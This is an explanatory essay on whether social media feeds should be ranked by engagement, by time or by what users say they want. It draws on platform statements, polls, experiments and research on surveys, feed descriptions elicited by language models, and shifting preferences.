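Platforms argue that people like algorithmic feeds more than they admit. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users say they prefer feeds without an algorithm but always engage less when they get such a feed. This argument assumes that engagement measures preference, which is the point in dispute.

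Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, offered better evidence in September 2026 when he told Australian journalists that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50 per cent and satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He explained that companies, brands and publishers post so often that they crowd out creators and, even more, friends.

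He was responding to Australia's proposed Digital Duty of Care bill, which would let people opt out of engagement-based ranking and see posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. The government hopes this will reduce addiction and the spread of harmful content. On 24 November it reached a deal in which the Australian Greens, a left-leaning party, would support the bill with amendments, according to *Australian government moves ahead with algorithm opt-out legislation* (Hutchinson, 2026). American authorities object to the plan, partly over control of US-owned businesses.

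Constantin observes that the bill's supporters want people to spend less time on Instagram, which is what Mosseri warns will happen. This is a fair answer to the engagement figure but not to the satisfaction figure, which concerns users' own judgement. To assess the satisfaction figure, outsiders would need to know what Instagram asked, whom it asked and how long those people had been using the chronological feed. Time matters because people who have just switched still follow the accounts they chose when an algorithm was filtering their feed. Someone who hadn't noticed they were following 300 shops might unfollow most of them within a month. Constantin also argues that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

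Polling gives some support to both sides. YouGov's 2026 survey *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent algorithmic ones. Perhaps the people whom algorithms serve best use social media most. But heavy use might also have shaped their tastes, or people who dislike algorithmic feeds might have cut back. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and many respondents may never have tried both kinds of feed.

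*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment in which American X users were paid to spend about seven weeks in mid-2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 of them completed it. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Among those who had used the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by about 0.06 standard deviations, a change that could be due to chance.

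Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with questions about life satisfaction. The estimated effects were declines of 0.03 SD for switching it on and 0.01 SD for switching it off. Engagement rose without a detectable change, for better or worse, in how people felt about their lives. Life satisfaction depends on health, money and family, so a feed could become noticeably better or worse without affecting it. Asking people about the feed itself, as Instagram apparently did, is a more sensitive test.

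The experiment supports part of Mosseri's explanation. News outlets wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11 per cent in the algorithmic feeds, so publishers do take up more room in unranked feeds. Entertainment accounts took up less, with 42 per cent of the posts in the chronological feeds and 52 per cent in the algorithmic ones. It is less clear whether the extra news makes users worse off, since they had chosen to follow those outlets.

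Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative political activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Users who turn an algorithm off keep the accounts it led them to follow, so a chronological feed is an imperfect record of what they would have chosen without the algorithm.

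More importantly, a chronological feed ranks posts by time, not by what users value, so a dull post from a minute ago appears above a cousin's wedding photographs from this morning. Suppose a user, if asked, would say she wanted to see five of the ten posts an engagement-based algorithm shows her and four of the ten newest posts from accounts she follows. Switching to the chronological feed would lower her satisfaction, as Mosseri says. But if the five and the four don't overlap, a feed that drew on both sources and ranked posts by her answers could show her all nine.

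## Can a recommender do better by asking people what they want?

To rank posts by a user's own answers, a platform needs an answer for every post it might show her, but she will give only a few. Early recommender systems ran into this problem. Netflix's relied on star ratings, but according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, getting people to rate everything they watched proved difficult, so designers turned to signals such as clicks. Platforms have since gone back to asking. Some survey people about individual posts and use a model to predict the missing answers, and some let people describe the feed they want. A few researchers hope to skip the questions and infer considered preferences from behaviour.

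### Predicting the answers people would give

An *item-level survey* asks about one post, for example whether it was worth the reader's time. The platform surveys a small random sample of users and trains a model on their answers to predict how any user would answer about any post. This prediction is added to the ranking formula alongside predicted likes and replies.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where staff from seven large platforms compared notes with academics. Five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about what they want. Surveying a random sample can capture users whom engagement data underrepresents, since most of that data comes from a small minority of very active users. People's answers can also contradict their behaviour. In 2022, Meta noticed that some Facebook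 users liked a post and then used the "show less" button to ask for less of the same.

The predictions are weak. One platform at the workshop put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, which means that the predictions account for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04). But a platform has a huge stock of posts to choose from, so even a weak predictor helps. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, then on average:

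answer (in SD above the mean) = correlation × prediction (in SD above the mean)

The top tenth of posts by predicted answer average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean prediction, so users' real answers about them would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean answer. A feed ranked by engagement already captures part of that gain.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of the method, used on Facebook's short-video feed. In a daily survey, a random sample of viewers rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. Engineers convert each rating to a yes or no and train a small model on the results. The model still uses engagement data, because its inputs include the main system's predictions of what the viewer will do. It learns which patterns of predicted behaviour go with real interest.

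When Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed about 48 per cent of the time. With the new model, that rose to about 63 per cent. In a test on more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

By 2024, several platforms had told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence. Meta's results help fill that gap. However, every deployment Meta describes improved retention, so we don't know what the company would do with a survey model that made people happier with their videos but less likely to return.

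A feed ranked by survey answers also depends on which questions the company chooses to ask. People asked whether something was "worth your time" rarely give it less than a 4 out of 5, and YouTube has used a scale on which four of the five options are favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

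### Describing a whole feed

Item surveys only cover posts the system already shows. The man whose feed is full of celebrity gossip could give every gossip post the lowest rating, and the platform still wouldn't learn that he wants news about the town council. Language models can now read a description of what he wants and judge posts against it, so he could tell the platform directly.

People are bad at writing these descriptions. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like. Half of them, chosen at random, then wrote a second description, following written guidance to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel and what to leave out. The other half answered a language model's questions on similar matters. A system built a feed from each description, choosing from up to 20,000 posts on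 the social network Bluesky, and participants compared their two feeds side by side.

Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed based on the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one based on their first description and 23 per cent had no preference. They liked 56 per cent of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 per cent and 28 per cent in the other feed. Written guidance brought no significant gain, with 33 per cent preferring the second feed and 28 per cent the first.

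The interviews helped by asking about things people had left out. One participant wanted news of "my community", and the model asked where that was. After the participant answered northeast Ohio, the feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts. But the added detail could also make feeds worse. Some participants found their interview feeds repetitive, and one who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after the interview, probably because few were available and the extra requirements diluted the main one.

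The interview may also have changed what people wanted. People who were interviewed gave lower ratings to the posts based on their first description than the other group gave to theirs, perhaps because the questions had made them more exacting. That fits the idea of preference construction.

Popowski and colleagues compared feeds built from participants' descriptions with each other, not with an engagement-based feed. Participants also judged the posts within the hour, while their ideals were fresh in their minds. The experiment shows that interviews help people say what they want, but not whether they would still be glad of the result after a month.

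In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) had 20 young adults put together a news feed for an imaginary person and compared the results with an engagement-maximising feed. The participants' own selections drew on more reliable sources, and they found them more satisfying. The researchers chose people whose behaviour diverged from their stated preferences and excluded four who showed no gap, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. People may also choose worthier news for an imaginary reader than for themselves.

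### When instructions and behaviour conflict

On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls that let Facebook users say in their own words what they want to see. Recommendations can change within the same session, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). Users can also edit a list of interests that Facebook has inferred from their behaviour. A topic they add gets extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, a request to the algorithm lasts three days (PPC Land, *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*).

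When a system treats an instruction as one signal among many, the user's later behaviour can cancel it. Suppose a user asks for less celebrity gossip and the system halves the score of every gossip post. A post that scored 0.6 now scores 0.3 and falls below a bicycle-repair video at 0.4. But she still stops to look at the gossip that does appear, so the system's predictions rise until a similar post would score 0.9 before halving. Halving reduces that to 0.45, which puts gossip back above the repair video even though she never withdrew her request.

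The log is the same whether she has changed her mind or is tempted by gossip. If she has changed her mind, her behaviour is newer information than her instruction. If gossip tempts her, she may have given the instruction precisely because she knew she would keep looking.

Trattner gives the example of someone who reads everything about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The feed keeps showing posts about the illness even after the results turn out to be reassuring. He proposes that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated duration unless the user lifts it, while the recommender could adapt a softer request to "show less" to the user's behaviour. Under this rule, people who change their minds have to say so. That seems a small burden, since otherwise people who are trying to resist something would have to keep repeating themselves.

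Better controls will do little for people who never use them. Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of users touched any ranking control beyond following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes. When people had to switch it on, 0.72 per cent did, but when it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. From a base of 1 or 2 per cent, that would still leave most people with the default feed.

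### Looking for considered choices in behaviour

If most people won't answer questions or adjust settings, a platform could look for behaviour that involves more thought. Return visits are one candidate, because in the two-self model the reflective self decides whether to open the app.

The timing method of Agarwal and colleagues, still untested on real users, relies on how long a post's effect lasts. Suppose one kind of post makes people twice as likely as usual to come back within a few hours, and then the effect disappears. Another kind makes them only slightly more likely to come back on any given day, but for weeks. The method would favour the second kind even if the first produced more visits this week.

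In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at Meta asked users of a real platform in 18 countries how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and collected 63,708 answers. A model that used people's past behaviour predicted with 78 per cent accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding their survey answers raised this to 83 per cent. In separate samples, the researchers asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time or matched their interests, and neither answer improved the predictions significantly.

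Bakhshi and colleagues present their question as a measure of long-term value to the user. Their results could also mean that next-day returns don't depend much on whether people find their time well spent, if knowing that a video was worth someone's time doesn't help to predict her return. The woman who swipes through Reels until one in the morning could truthfully answer that she is very likely to be back. The evidence for this is limited, because one answer about one video may add little to a month of behavioural records. But next-day returns also cover only a short time, and the timing method would count a burst of returns that soon fades as a sign of moreishness.

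*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models the pull of instant gratification separately from the lasting benefit of what people consume. Someone who picks a thriller over a documentary may have expected more benefit from it or found it harder to resist, and a record of choices alone doesn't show which. The proposed method therefore combines choices with explicit feedback, which still requires asking users.

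### When the feed changes what people want

Surveys and interviews measure people's current tastes, but a feed can change those tastes. Suppose that in January a user rates celebrity feuds 1 out of 5 and local politics 4. Her feed shows her mostly feuds, and by December she rates feuds 4 and politics 2. The feed suits her very well judged by her December ratings, but it has failed judged by her January ones. A platform that aims for high ratings next year can get them by finding better posts, but also by shifting its users' tastes toward the posts it already has.

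Ratings leave out the meta-preferences that Ashton and Franklin describe. In December the user could enjoy the feuds and still wish she didn't. Someone whose feed had led her to choral music might give it the same 4 out of 5 and be delighted with the change. An item survey would record the same rating for both women, but asking each whether she is glad to have acquired the taste would reveal the difference.

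This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a feed can change meta-preferences too. After another year the first woman may see nothing wrong with her interest in feuds, and it isn't clear whether she has become more relaxed or has merely adapted. Asking what she thinks of her new attitude doesn't settle this, because the feed may have changed that opinion as well. It would help more to ask users beforehand which changes they would welcome, then ask again after the changes, ideally once they have spent a few weeks on a different feed. A change that a user approves of each time is probably a welcome one. Prior approval can't be a strict requirement, though, because people can come to love something, such as choral music, without having wanted to beforehand.

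It's also unclear whether a recommender should always defer to people's reflective preferences. A tired nurse may say in a survey that she wants history lectures because she thinks she ought to want them, when an hour of comedy would do her more good. Reflection can also be partisan. In the Twitter simulation, ranking by stated preference removed many of the other side's posts. But a stated preference isn't necessarily a reflective one. If the nurse thought realistically about her evenings, she might ask for comedy on weekdays and a lecture on Sundays. A platform can test for aspirational answers by giving people what they asked for and then asking whether they were glad of it. Some people will still endorse ideals that make them miserable, though, and no survey can settle whether a recommender should serve their ideals or their comfort.

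### What if people leave?

A Netflix engineer has asked what it means if people unsubscribe when the service gives them what they say they want. Subscribers who asked for documentaries and then cancelled may have been describing the people they would like to be. Cancelling takes a deliberate decision, so it is better evidence of what people want than a short session is, and a rise in cancellations should count against a feed built on stated preferences.

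The cancellations aren't conclusive, however. The service may have picked dull documentaries. Or the old feed may have kept people subscribed out of habit, and a less tempting one let them notice that they didn't need the service. The service could ask former subscribers a few months later whether they missed it. If most were relieved to be gone, their earlier loyalty was a poor sign that they valued it.

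A company may also judge the results too early. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then exceeded that of a comparison group. At Facebook, a random group of users whose feeds had fewer quality safeguards were more active after one month and less active after two years. Both companies used measures of quality, not users' stated preferences, but the effects of using stated preferences could easily be delayed too.

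*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent test of whether alternative rankings reduce the time people spend on a platform. The researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of Americans around the 2024 presidential election. Over six months, they randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, either with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties or with posts likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible outlets. None of the five ranked posts by stated preference.

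Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds a day on X. The increase on X suggests that replacing a platform's existing ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend there.

People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms with the changed feeds, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* also reports no significant effects on answers to a survey question placed in people's feeds each week. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which may have weakened all of these effects, since most people use social media mainly on their phones. To answer the Netflix engineer, a service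 would have to rank by what its users say they want, keep doing so long enough to see who cancels, and then ask those people why.
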